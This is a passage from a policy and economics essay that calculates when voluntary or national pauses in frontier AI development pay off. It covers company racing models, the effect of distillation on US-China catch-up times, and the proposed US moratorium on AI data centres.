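
The company can compare this gain with what it would lose by stopping, measured as a share of its own stake, which is everything it would lose in a catastrophe. The table gives illustrative calculations for three companies.

| Cost of stopping | Total risk needed to stop alone | Total risk above which stopping alone no longer pays | Total risk needed if all three stop |
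|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 99.6% | 2% |
| 10% | 35% | 93% | 10% |
| 15% | none is enough | – | 15% |

If pausing means a loss of 2%, a company is justified in pausing alone once q reaches about 2.1%, which makes the total risk from all three companies about 6%. If all three pause, each loses the same 2% but the whole risk disappears, so a total risk of 2% is enough. The restriction in the reference example, with half the loss and half the effect, gives nearly the same two thresholds. The threshold for acting alone is about three times as high because the company removes only its own third of the risk. With five companies, that threshold would be a total risk of about 10%.

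At higher costs, the threshold for acting alone rises faster than the cost. The gain q(1 − q)² peaks at 14.8 percentage points, when q is one-third and the total risk is about 70%. A pause that costs 15% of the company's stake is therefore never worth it alone, although it would be worth it for all three companies together at any total risk above 15%. The peak is lower with more companies. With five, it is 8.2 points, so even a 10% cost is too high for one company to pause alone.

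The upper limit has the same cause. At a total risk of 93%, each of the three companies has a 59% chance of causing the catastrophe. If one stops, the probability that the other two cause it is still 83%. Stopping therefore raises the chance of survival by only 10 percentage points, which just offsets the 10% loss from stopping. At higher total risks, stopping alone isn't worthwhile because the others would probably cause the catastrophe anyway.

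This limit depends on when the company pays. The calculation assumes that it bears the cost even if the catastrophe happens, which is reasonable for revenue lost this year. But much of the cost of a pause is a weaker market position later, which a catastrophe would destroy anyway. Suppose the whole cost c comes later. A company that stops then keeps a share 1 − c of its stake with probability (1 − q)^(n−1), and one that continues keeps its full stake with probability (1 − q)^n. Stopping is better whenever q is greater than c, however dangerous the competitors are. For three companies, this means the total risk must be above 27% if the cost is 10%, or above 39% if the cost is 15%, with no upper limit. So the argument that a pause is pointless because others will cause the catastrophe anyway is strongest for immediate costs and weak for future ones.

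The model also overstates how much risk one company's pause removes, because companies that train their systems in similar ways may make the same mistakes. If their failures always coincided, the pause would not reduce the risk at all.

### If competitors slow down or speed up

So far we have assumed that competitors' risk stays the same when one company pauses. A common objection is that a pause by the leader would also slow its followers, because they draw on its work or may copy its example. Copying has some precedent. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. But this is weak evidence about what competitors would do if the leader paused, because they copied a framework, and none of the three companies had yet had to pause under its policy.

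The next table shows how high the total risk must be to justify one of three companies stopping alone, depending on how its competitors respond. It uses costs that the company bears in any case, and the figures are again illustrative.

| Change in each competitor's risk | Cost of 2% | Cost of 10% | Cost of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | 4.3% | 23% | 36% |
| Stays the same | 6% | 35% | none is enough |
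| Rises by 20% | 11% | none is enough | none is enough |
| Rises by 50% | none is enough | none is enough | none is enough |

Modest responses have large effects because there are two competitors. If each becomes 20% safer, the pause removes almost 40% more risk than the company itself contributed, and even a cost of 15% can be justified. If each becomes 50% more dangerous, their added risk cancels the reduction from the pause, and the world is no safer whatever the probability of catastrophe. This second case illustrates Anthropic's worry, though the company doesn't estimate how strongly competitors would react.

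The threshold also depends on which company pauses. If the most careful company pauses, and it poses half the risk of each competitor, the threshold at a cost of 2% rises from 6% to about 11% even if no competitor responds. Careful companies are probably the first to pause voluntarily, so voluntary pauses are likely to reduce total risk by a smaller fraction than the pausing companies' share of the industry.

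### Why companies race for a commercial prize

These tables assume a speed for competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) derives that speed from what companies stand to gain. In its model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The period runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Getting there early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what they all have at stake.

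When the companies race, they spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, which is close to a halt. They would then take 69 months to finish and face a 6% risk. The companies would be better off under the rule even without counting the losses to the public.

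Gan explains the gap by calculating how much one more month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a company accepts it. Under the common rule, the month must lower it by at least 0.25 percentage points to compensate for receiving profits later. A racing company requires 8.3 points. It counts only the reduction in its own hazard, which is a third of the benefit, so the requirement rises from 0.25 to 0.75 points. The risk of losing the prize adds another 7.5.

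If one company slows to 0.06% of its computing power, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would. The other two slow down a little, from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan's figures imply that it would have fallen to about 61% if the others had not responded. The objection that restraint slows competitors is therefore correct in this model, but their slowing adds only about four percentage points to the benefit.

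Gan's payoff formula also shows why no company would volunteer to slow down alone. A company that did so would finish about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one-third to about 1%. Together with the delay, this would reduce the value of its stake by about 54% if the world survives. The probability of survival would rise from 25% to 43%, but the company's stake would still be worth only about 20% of its original value, compared with 25% if it raced. Slowing down alone would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe to about 45%. If all three companies slowed down, none would fall behind the others, and each could expect about 83% of the original value.

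Some of these numbers follow directly from the scenario's assumptions. The 75% is again the AI Futures Project's figure. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that companies choose the 50% research share, which means the model isn't evidence that real companies would race this hard. The gap is much smaller, but still there, if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, and a racing company accepts a month of delay for a 1.7-point reduction in risk.

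Even the direction of the competitors' response is uncertain. Gan finds that when one of three companies shows a small amount of restraint, the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company keeps without winning it, and speed up if it is worth less. In the scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount. A company that wanted to lead by example would need to know whether the prize in the real market is above or below that threshold.

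### When companies can react to each other

In Gan's model, companies choose a speed once and keep to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research and institutions advance at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more advanced company stays within what current safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, both companies face the same risk of a catastrophe that would end their profits, and this risk can grow the further ahead of safety research that company gets. The companies are "pacing" when they both move at exactly speed g.

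When a company develops at full speed, its own profits grow at rate α and its competitor's profits shrink at rate β, where α is larger than β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is the same at every distance beyond safety, the effective hazard equals that hazard. The last column of the table illustrates the case where α = 40% a year, β = 20% a year and g = 0.5.

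| Effective hazard | What the companies can settle into | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 10% a year |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing | 10% to 20% a year |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 20% a year |

Each limit is the hazard at which slowing down breaks even. The lower limit applies when both companies slow down together. Each gives up some growth from its own work but suffers less from its competitor's, so the net sacrifice is small. The upper limit applies to a company whose competitor always races. It gives up the same growth without that benefit, so slowing down is worthwhile only at a higher hazard. In the illustration, the upper limit is twice the lower one.

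Between the limits, both companies generally prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it on its own. Each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down until a relentless competitor catches up earns only 1.5% less than it would by racing. Such a small loss is enough to keep the race going, which suggests that a modest change in incentives or expectations could sometimes end it.

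High risk leads to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model but not in Gan's, where companies race at a 75% risk. Gan's companies can't react to each other's speed, and the model sets the prize high enough to keep them racing. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that only the most advanced company creates danger, so a leader that slows down removes all of the risk until its competitor catches up. A leader couldn't do that if there were several independent sources of danger. They also count only the companies' lost profits. Companies that cared about the public's losses as well would start pacing at a lower hazard.

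### Hidden progress and embedded evaluators

Pacing is harder to sustain when companies can't see each other's unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a model and releasing it, during which the competitor knows nothing about it. A company that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains a lead of 1 − g for each unit of time in the lag. If g is 0.5, a one-year lag gives it a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. It keeps this lead even if the competitor starts racing on finding out.

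Pacing therefore fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower limit, survives any lag if it is above the upper limit, and between the two survives only if the lag is short enough. A higher hazard allows a longer lag. If companies in the illustration discount future profits at 25% a year, pacing can withstand a lag of about eight months when the hazard is 11% a year, and about four years when it is 15%. Secrecy does the most damage when the hazard is only just high enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

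Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy, meaning independent experts who work inside a company and could report on its progress before release. Anthropic promised to give such evaluators the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman quickly followed on September 12, 2026, with a pledge that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic had just abandoned its promise to pause, however, because it couldn't count on competitors to follow. Letting evaluators in doesn't require a company to fall behind its competitors, which probably explains much of the difference.

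The first arrangements are narrower than the remedy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, and that the rules for access and reporting are not yet settled. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four firms get access to some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, in the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

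The OpenAI evaluations also focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. A competitor wouldn't necessarily learn from reports on those questions how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are, which is the information that would shorten the lag.

Evaluators could still reduce risk without slowing anyone down if they led companies to put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, if all three companies raised the share of computing power they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the 75% scenario would fall to 54%, even though they would race faster. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

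## One country slows its AI developers while a rival continues

A government can slow all of its AI companies at once, so that none falls behind a domestic competitor, but they may still fall behind foreign ones. The most discussed case is the United States slowing down while China continues. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on "pacing" the frontier, which means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI systems advance. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out rules that the United States could introduce on its own.

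### Four domestic rules and their example figures

The simplest rule in the proposal is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. Regulators could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder version would require at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. A third option would let companies use a model in their own research only after some time had passed since it finished training, perhaps nine months. The group's preferred rule, which needs the most preparation, is a cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government would set a limit such as 1% a month.

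The AI Futures Project illustrates the cap with the scenario that Gan's models borrow. In that scenario, companies at full speed finish the transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover along the way. The cap lowers that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this means a risk of roughly 1% a month from each company. At exactly 1%, their combined risk would reach 40% in about 17 months, so a longer transition would need a lower monthly average to stay at 40%.

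The post also estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China in capabilities, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. All of these figures are judgments, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how fast the transition will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The lead is how long ago the best American models were as good as China's best are now. The catch-up time is how long China would need to match today's best American models. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps, and notes that the second is less certain because it is a forecast.

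The two would be equal if China advanced at the same speed whatever the United States did. But Chinese labs adopt methods that American labs discovered, and they train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. If American labs stopped, Chinese labs would soon have less to learn from them.

Gan turned this into a formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026. Let G₀ be the capability gap when the leader halts. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount a each month, and learning from the leader closes a share δ of whatever gap remains. The catch-up time is then

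T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u is the follower's monthly progress from learning from the leader divided by its monthly progress from its own research, both measured at the moment of the halt. Suppose the gap is 100 units, a is 3.4 units a month and δ is 13.3% a month. At first the follower advances by 3.4 + 13.3 = 16.7 units a month, which would close the gap in six months if the speed lasted. But the follower slows down as the gap narrows. After six months 31 units are left, and it is advancing by 7.5 units a month. Since u is 13.3/3.4, or 3.9, the catch-up time is ln(4.9)/0.133, or 12 months.

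These values were chosen to match the AI Futures Project's estimate, so they don't confirm it, but they show what it implies. For a six-month lead to take a year to close, about 80% of the follower's current progress must come from learning from the leader. The share would have to be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

### Slower followers as negative leakage

In the general formula, a follower that slows down when the leader stops is a case of negative leakage. If a month of normal progress counts as one unit of activity, a 12-month American halt removes 12 units. China would also have made 12 units of progress in that time, but it makes only 6, the size of the original gap. The halt therefore removes 6 units outside the restriction and 12 inside, so ℓ is −0.5. In general, ℓ over the catch-up period equals the lead divided by the catch-up time, minus 1.

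The table applies the formula to this case, assuming that the two countries advance at the same pace, so the leader's participation share s is 0.5. It also assumes that the leader loses 1% as much from the halt as it would from a catastrophe, that r is 0.5, and that risk is proportional to activity. The break-even probability is then 4% divided by (1 − ℓ). All the thresholds are illustrative calculations.

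| Response abroad | Leakage rate ℓ | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Follower speeds up, replacing 30% of what stopped | 0.3 | 5.7% |
| No response | 0 | 4.0% |
| 8-month lead takes 12 months to close | −0.33 | 3.0% |
| 6-month lead takes 12 months to close | −0.5 | 2.7% |
| 4-month lead takes 12 months to close | −0.67 | 2.4% |
| Follower stops completely | −1 | 2.0% |

Negative leakage can at most halve the threshold, because a follower can't do more than stop. The effect is larger if risk is concentrated near full coverage. With a curvature k of 2, the threshold falls from 8% when the follower doesn't respond to 3.6% when ℓ is −0.5.

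The calculation favors the pause in one respect, because it counts slower Chinese progress as a reduction in danger even though China would still reach the same capabilities later. Whether the delay makes anyone safer depends on how both countries use it.

### How much of China's progress depends on the United States

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, measured by public release date. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimated in December 2026 that the actual lead is about two months longer because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

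It is harder to estimate how far behind China would be if it couldn't follow anyone. ChinaTalk puts the gap at 13 to 14 months, relying mainly on an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The IFP estimate starts with computing power. The top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following is somewhat larger, since Chinese labs can also pick up research ideas and wait for training data to become cheaper.

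In a separate policy report, IFP estimates that America has about 10 times China's computing power and a lead of about 8 months. It cites an American industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about 7 months to that lead. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who said the gap could almost double without distillation. The two estimates are similar, but they probably draw on much of the same limited evidence.

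The 13-month figure applies to a China that could never have copied anything. After a halt, Chinese labs could keep learning from the last American models, so the catch-up time would probably fall between the present lead and 13 months. The AI Futures Project's figure of one year is near the top of that range.

The computing estimate can also show how much of its lead the United States would lose in a partial slowdown. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it adds 13 months to the lead, each doubling adds a little over three. A rule that halved the computing power for American research would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, which supports ChinaTalk's argument that the United States could give up a lot of computing power and lose less of its lead than people expect. But if a company now uses half of its computing power for capability research, as Gan's full-speed scenario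 assumes, the 5% rule would be a tenfold cut. By the same arithmetic, that would shorten the lead by about 11 months, most of the 13 that computing power provides.

### Evidence that China could keep going

Distillation happens on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million interactions to three Chinese companies using over 24,000 accounts. The Hindustan Times reported that by September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has copied a capability, others can distil it from that developer's model.

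The volume of copying doesn't show how much progress it causes. Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. The large gains come from that later stage. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits of distillation as uneven, and largest in areas where a lab has no complete training process of its own.

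If they are right, a halt would gain less time. When Gan keeps the six-month lead but lowers the share of progress that comes from the leader from 81% to 41%, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. The leakage rate is then about −0.2, and the threshold in the earlier table would be 3.3%. If the rival learned nothing from the leader, catching up would take exactly as long as the lead.

Chinese labs might also invent more efficient methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with little computing power to compete: it can develop better methods faster than its rivals, replicate theirs, or train on their models' outputs. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs have an advantage in developing better methods, because American labs can run more experiments and benefit from Chinese inventions.

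Several measurements show Chinese or open models catching up with the leading American or closed ones. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that in each generation, open models take half as long as in the previous one to match the first closed model. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap for leading Chinese open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Stanford's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a small difference in scores can still correspond to several months of work. A shrinking lead is also ambiguous evidence about what an American pause would do, because either better copying or better independent research would shrink the lead, and a pause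 would slow only the copying.

Much of China's independent research also runs on foreign hardware. According to IFP estimates quoted in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power comes from remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. Both sources help China continue through an American pause, but the United States can restrict them. In Gan's model, research output rises with the square root of computing power, so losing 45% of it, roughly the two sources combined, would slow a country's own research by about 26%. Gan calculates that a 25% cut would extend the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5.

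It is hard to tell how much of the recent slowdown in Chinese AI development comes from reduced distillation and how much from reduced access to rented chips, because both were restricted at around the same time. Anthropic says that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around the defences. The US government also tightened the rules on renting out chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has postponed releases and that the gap could widen to nine months. Successful defences would also reduce the effect of a pause on China, because Chinese labs would already have lost access to the models that the pause would withhold.

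Theft could make the calculation irrelevant, because a country that steals the leader's best model closes the gap immediately. A long pause gives thieves more time to steal that model, but there is no newer model to steal while the pause lasts.

### What a one-year pause achieves in Gan's simulations

Gan's simulations cover the same transition as the three-company model, but with two countries. The follower starts six months behind and never slows down voluntarily. A month of its safety research adds half as much knowledge as a month of the leader's at full speed. In the pause scenario, the leader stops capability research for 12 months, which is the longest it can pause and still stay ahead. It moves the computing power to safety research during the pause and then resumes at full speed.

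By Gan's formulas, the year of extra safety research cuts the leader's hazard at the restart by almost 90%. The country later loses part of this gain because its stock of chips has kept growing. The remaining development therefore takes 11 months instead of 18, which leaves less time for further safety work.

How much one country's pause lowers the risk depends on whether the danger ends everywhere once the first country finishes. Under first-arrival closure it does, for example because that country uses its AI to prevent a catastrophe elsewhere. The pause then lowers the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, close to the 27% that Gan finds when both countries pause for a year. Under independent closure, the follower's danger continues until it finishes too, and the pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%.

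When catastrophe is almost certain without a pause, cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe, measures the pause's effect better than the change in p does. Under independent closure, the pause lowers p by only five percentage points but cuts cumulative hazard by 39%, from 4.61 to 2.81. The other 61% remains largely because the follower produces most of the hazard and the leader's pause affects that part only indirectly. Under first-arrival closure, the pause cuts cumulative hazard by 79%, from 1.61 to 0.34.

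If the leader loses 1% as much from the pause as it would from a catastrophe, dividing that 1% by these shares gives break-even probabilities of about 1.3% and 2.6%. The same conversion for the AI Futures Project's risk cap, from 75% to 40%, removes 63% of the hazard and gives 1.6%. Because 99% could be rounded from anything between 98.5% and 99.5%, and 94% from anything between 93.5% and 94.5%, the true value of the 2.6% threshold could be between about 2.1% and 3.2%.

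Going from a scenario with an 80% or 99% risk to a threshold of a few percent assumes that every source of danger, in both countries and at every level of capability, is smaller by the same factor. If American systems turned out to be fairly safe and the follower's remained dangerous, a pause by the leader would remove a smaller share of the total risk, and the threshold would be higher.

Although the threshold for total risk is higher under independent closure, the pause prevents more risk there than under first-arrival closure when risks are small, because the follower's later development also becomes somewhat safer. If the government estimates only the risk that its own developers would create at full speed, the pause breaks even when that risk is about 1.1% under first-arrival closure and about 0.8% under independent closure. The threshold for total risk is higher only because the same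 technology creates much more total risk when both countries have to finish safely.

At the scenario's own high risks, the order is reversed. The leader could give up up to 51% of its stake for the pause under first-arrival closure, but only about 5% under independent closure, because the follower would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. A slower transition changes the result less. If the transition takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best pause under first-arrival closure lowers the risk from 87% to 49%, which removes 67% of the hazard and gives a threshold of 1.5%.

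### Domestic rules that raise global risk

Gan also simulated simplified versions of the other rules. The probabilities in the table are the published model results, and the thresholds are illustrative calculations assuming a cost of 1% for every rule.

| Rule in the leading country | Global risk, first arrival | Global risk, independent | Threshold, first arrival | Threshold, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
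| None | 80% | 99% | – | – |
| 12-month pause with extra safety research | 29% | 94% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 12-month pause, all computing power to customers | 71% | 96% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| 70% customers, 25% safety, 5% capability research | 41% | 86% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Only older models in AI research | 87% | 97% | none | 4.2% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% | none | too close to call |

Most of the benefit of a pause comes from the safety research. Under first-arrival closure, a year-long pause removes 79% of the hazard if the leader does safety research, but only 23% if it just serves customers. The 70–25–5 rule removes nearly as much as the pause with safety research under first-arrival closure, and more under independent closure. But the rule delays the end of the transition by about 15 months, compared with 5 for the pause. If the cost depended only on this delay, the probability of catastrophe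 needed to justify the rule under first-arrival closure would be over 4% when the pause's was 1.3%.

Under first-arrival closure, the risk ceiling and the limit on research models have no threshold because both raise global risk. The leader's own risk falls from 75% to 65% with the ceiling and to 68% with the limit. Global risk rises because the follower's contribution to it increases from 13 percentage points to 47 with the ceiling and 36 with the limit.

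Both rules slow the leader late in the transition. At full speed, the leader gets through the second half of the capability range in about three months, and that half contains three-quarters of the leader's hazard. Slowing this stage gives the follower time to operate highly capable systems of its own, with less safety knowledge, before either country completes the transition. A pause at the beginning of the transition adds the delay while both countries' systems are much less dangerous.

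Long delays can have the same effect even when they start early. If the leader spends 0.85% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety, it barely stays ahead. The global risk under first-arrival closure is then 67%, compared with 41% if the leader spends 5% on capability research. Spending only 0.06%, the share that suited three companies without a foreign rival, would let the follower overtake the leader after about 14 months.

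These results conflict with the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late, when it argues time is most valuable because more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Gan's calibration leaves this out by assuming that a month of safety research at a given level of effort always adds the same amount of knowledge. Gan's ceiling also works by slowing development and shifting computing power to safety, whereas the proposed cap would reward companies for choosing safer designs or monitoring their systems more closely. The simulations are therefore a reason for caution about caps that reduce risk mainly by delaying development late, but they don't show that every cap would backfire. The AI Futures Project accepts that extra time at lower capability may be better if the leader can't prevent theft and distillation.

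### The objection that restraint gives China the lead

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." A complete halt of one month uses up a month of the time China would need to catch up, which may be about a year rather than six to nine months. A slowdown uses less. In Gan's calibration, the follower never overtakes a leader that continues at about 13% of its full speed, because the follower by itself could only match that speed.

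The AI Futures Project adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close, but this works only if the government notices in time. In Gan's simulation, the leader has no catch-up time left after the full 12-month pause, so a cautious government would have to resume development earlier and accept a smaller reduction in risk.

Another of its replies is that China might slow down too, since it also wants AI development to go safely. So far there is little sign of this. Washington and Beijing both rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace AI development. The state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its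 own progress is the problem. The thresholds calculated here depend only on Chinese labs having less to copy, so they don't require China to slow down voluntarily.

The reply about security is stronger. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they race to build more capable systems, China could steal those systems almost immediately. If companies slowed development and used the time to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead at the stage where it matters most.

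ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make companies wait longer before releasing new models. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese labs would start learning from those models six months later, and the balance between the countries might barely change. But companies would keep developing more capable systems internally, so the rule would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of them.

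Chinese labs may not always depend on American models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one Chinese outlet, he said that copying could narrow the gap but was unlikely to let the company take the lead. If other Chinese labs also stop distilling and succeed without it, a later American pause will gain less time than one now.

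A government that shares Sacks's worry can add the expected strategic loss to the cost of a pause. If it estimates that loss at 4% of its stake, the total cost is 5%, and the thresholds for Gan's one-year pause rise from 1.3% to about 6% for first-arrival closure and from 2.6% to about 13% for independent closure. The survey median of 10% then exceeds only the first-arrival threshold, and the median of 5% exceeds neither.

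## A national ban on new data centres and the computing that moves abroad

A government can also slow AI by restricting the supply of computers. In March 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of AI data centres in the United States and restrict exports of the hardware that goes into them. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. By early November it had 20 co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, a commentary hostile to the bill.

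Neither chamber of Congress has passed the moratorium bill. In March most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November, and two weeks later a group of them called for the bill's passage, as the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump, who wants more data centres, could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, which has 56 Democrats, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*.

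### What the bill would stop, and for how long

The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or with racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each. From the day the bill became law, construction or upgrading of these sites could not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished data centres. Companies could keep running existing sites and training models in them.

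The ban has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws that make companies get the government's approval before they release an AI product, give workers part of the economic gains, and set conditions for future data centres covering electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union jobs. One of these laws would also have to expressly end the ban. Only the approval requirement bears directly on catastrophe, so a dispute about electricity bills could keep the ban in force after Congress had settled the safety rules. Congress could also repeal the ban without passing these laws.

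Since existing sites stay open, the leading developers could keep expanding for a while by taking over computing from other users. Epoch AI estimates that they used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they started with half and took all the rest, their computing would double. Epoch AI also estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a doubling equals about seven months of normal growth. A short ban might therefore remove less of the risk than the reference example assumes (r = 0.5), even with no leakage.

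### The export clause

On its own, a construction ban would encourage companies to send their chips abroad. The bill therefore requires the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. A company that moved a planned data centre from Ohio to Malaysia, for example, could not export the equipment for it from the United States.

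Like the trade bans in the Montreal Protocol, the clause gives outsiders a reason to join, because countries with comparable laws could still buy the hardware. To qualify, a country would need laws like those that would end the American construction ban, but it would not have to ban construction itself. Computing could then move there without limit, though under stricter rules than the United States has today. Few countries, if any, would qualify at first.

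Enforcement would be difficult. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Many chips would therefore never pass through the United States, so the clause would depend on American authority over shipments between foreign countries. Smugglers already evade narrower controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia.

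### Construction in other countries

There seems to be no published estimate of the leakage rate ℓ for AI computing, so the evidence on volume and speed can only suggest a range.

SemiAnalysis expects 38 gigawatts (GW) of new US data-centre capacity in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. If 40% of that moved abroad, other countries would need about 15 GW of additional capacity in one year. China expects to add 8 GW in 2026, according to Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW of large projects planned outside the United States, Europe and China, but they will take years to complete. A 100-megawatt site takes under 12 months to build in China, about 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany, according to Lacalle.

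Some companies are already looking abroad. Sunnucks reports in *Data center diaspora* that Alphabet announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia the day after the November elections, though it must have begun planning well before. An executive Sunnucks quotes expects "diversification, not an exodus". NDTV Profit reports in *Carney's Push To Build Canadian Data Centers Is Running Into Backlash* that Canada has only five large data centres in operation but another 159 announced or under construction. But two Canadian municipalities have imposed one-year bans, and Manitoba's premier vetoed a project near Winnipeg, so there is opposition in some of the places that might receive American projects.

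Local bans in the United States are weak evidence of what a national ban would do. SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 of them against individual projects and found that they were likely to delay only 2.3 GW. Most stop new applications but leave approved projects alone, whereas the federal bill would also stop the 22 GW of the 2027 total where builders have already started vertical construction. A developer blocked by one town can also move to another, but a national ban would prevent this. Singapore's moratorium of 2019–2022 and the halt on new grid connections around Dublin, both described by Marex (2026), are closer precedents, but they also seem to have no published leakage rate.

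### Renting computing abroad

Renting computing abroad is faster than building data centres there because the data centres already exist. Chinese companies do this at scale. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*. American companies could do the same.

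The bill's export clause covers hardware but doesn't mention renting. It would still limit how much new hardware foreign cloud companies could install, so their customers would mostly compete for existing machines. The world's total computing power would then stay the same, but more of it would go to frontier development.

Congress could extend the clause to remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing over time. This takes more administration, and American cloud companies may lose business.

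### Chips that American companies no longer buy

American data centres received about 78% of the world's new AI computing in the first half of 2026, according to an Epoch AI estimate reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would look for other customers and probably cut prices, much as a carbon price in some countries makes fuel cheaper in the rest.

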